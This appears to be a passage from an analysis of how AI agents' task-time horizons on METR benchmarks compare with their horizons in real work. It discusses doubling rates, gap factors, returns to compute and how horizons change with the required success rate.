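With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a twelvefold gap means a delay of about 13 months, and a 27-fold gap means about 17 months. Dividing every horizon by the same number doesn't change the return to compute, because each tenfold increase in compute still multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

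Some evidence suggests the factor could stay constant. Agents improved at similar rates on METR's messier and cleaner tasks. Their horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming and science, but grew at a similar pace. A difference in how long insiders and newcomers take would also produce a constant factor, unless it varied with task length.

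Missing feedback at work could widen the gap between benchmark and work horizons. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so it may lengthen benchmark horizons faster. If horizons double every 3.6 months on benchmarks but every five months at work, as in the fit with separate slopes, a twelvefold gap would grow to about 23-fold in a year. Returns to compute would then be lower at work, since an increase in compute that multiplied benchmark horizons by 2.8 would multiply work horizons by only about 2.1.

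The factor also seems to be larger at an 80% success rate than at 50%, though estimates of 99% horizons are too uncertain to compare. Horizons could therefore lag further behind the benchmarks in jobs that require very reliable work than in jobs where someone checks every result.

A company could measure the growth rate more reliably by saving a sample of the tasks its staff delegated, with the files as they were at the time, and running each new model on that sample. Changes in what people delegate would then not affect the trend. People would still have to judge much of the work, and the company would need to keep later solutions out of the models' training data.
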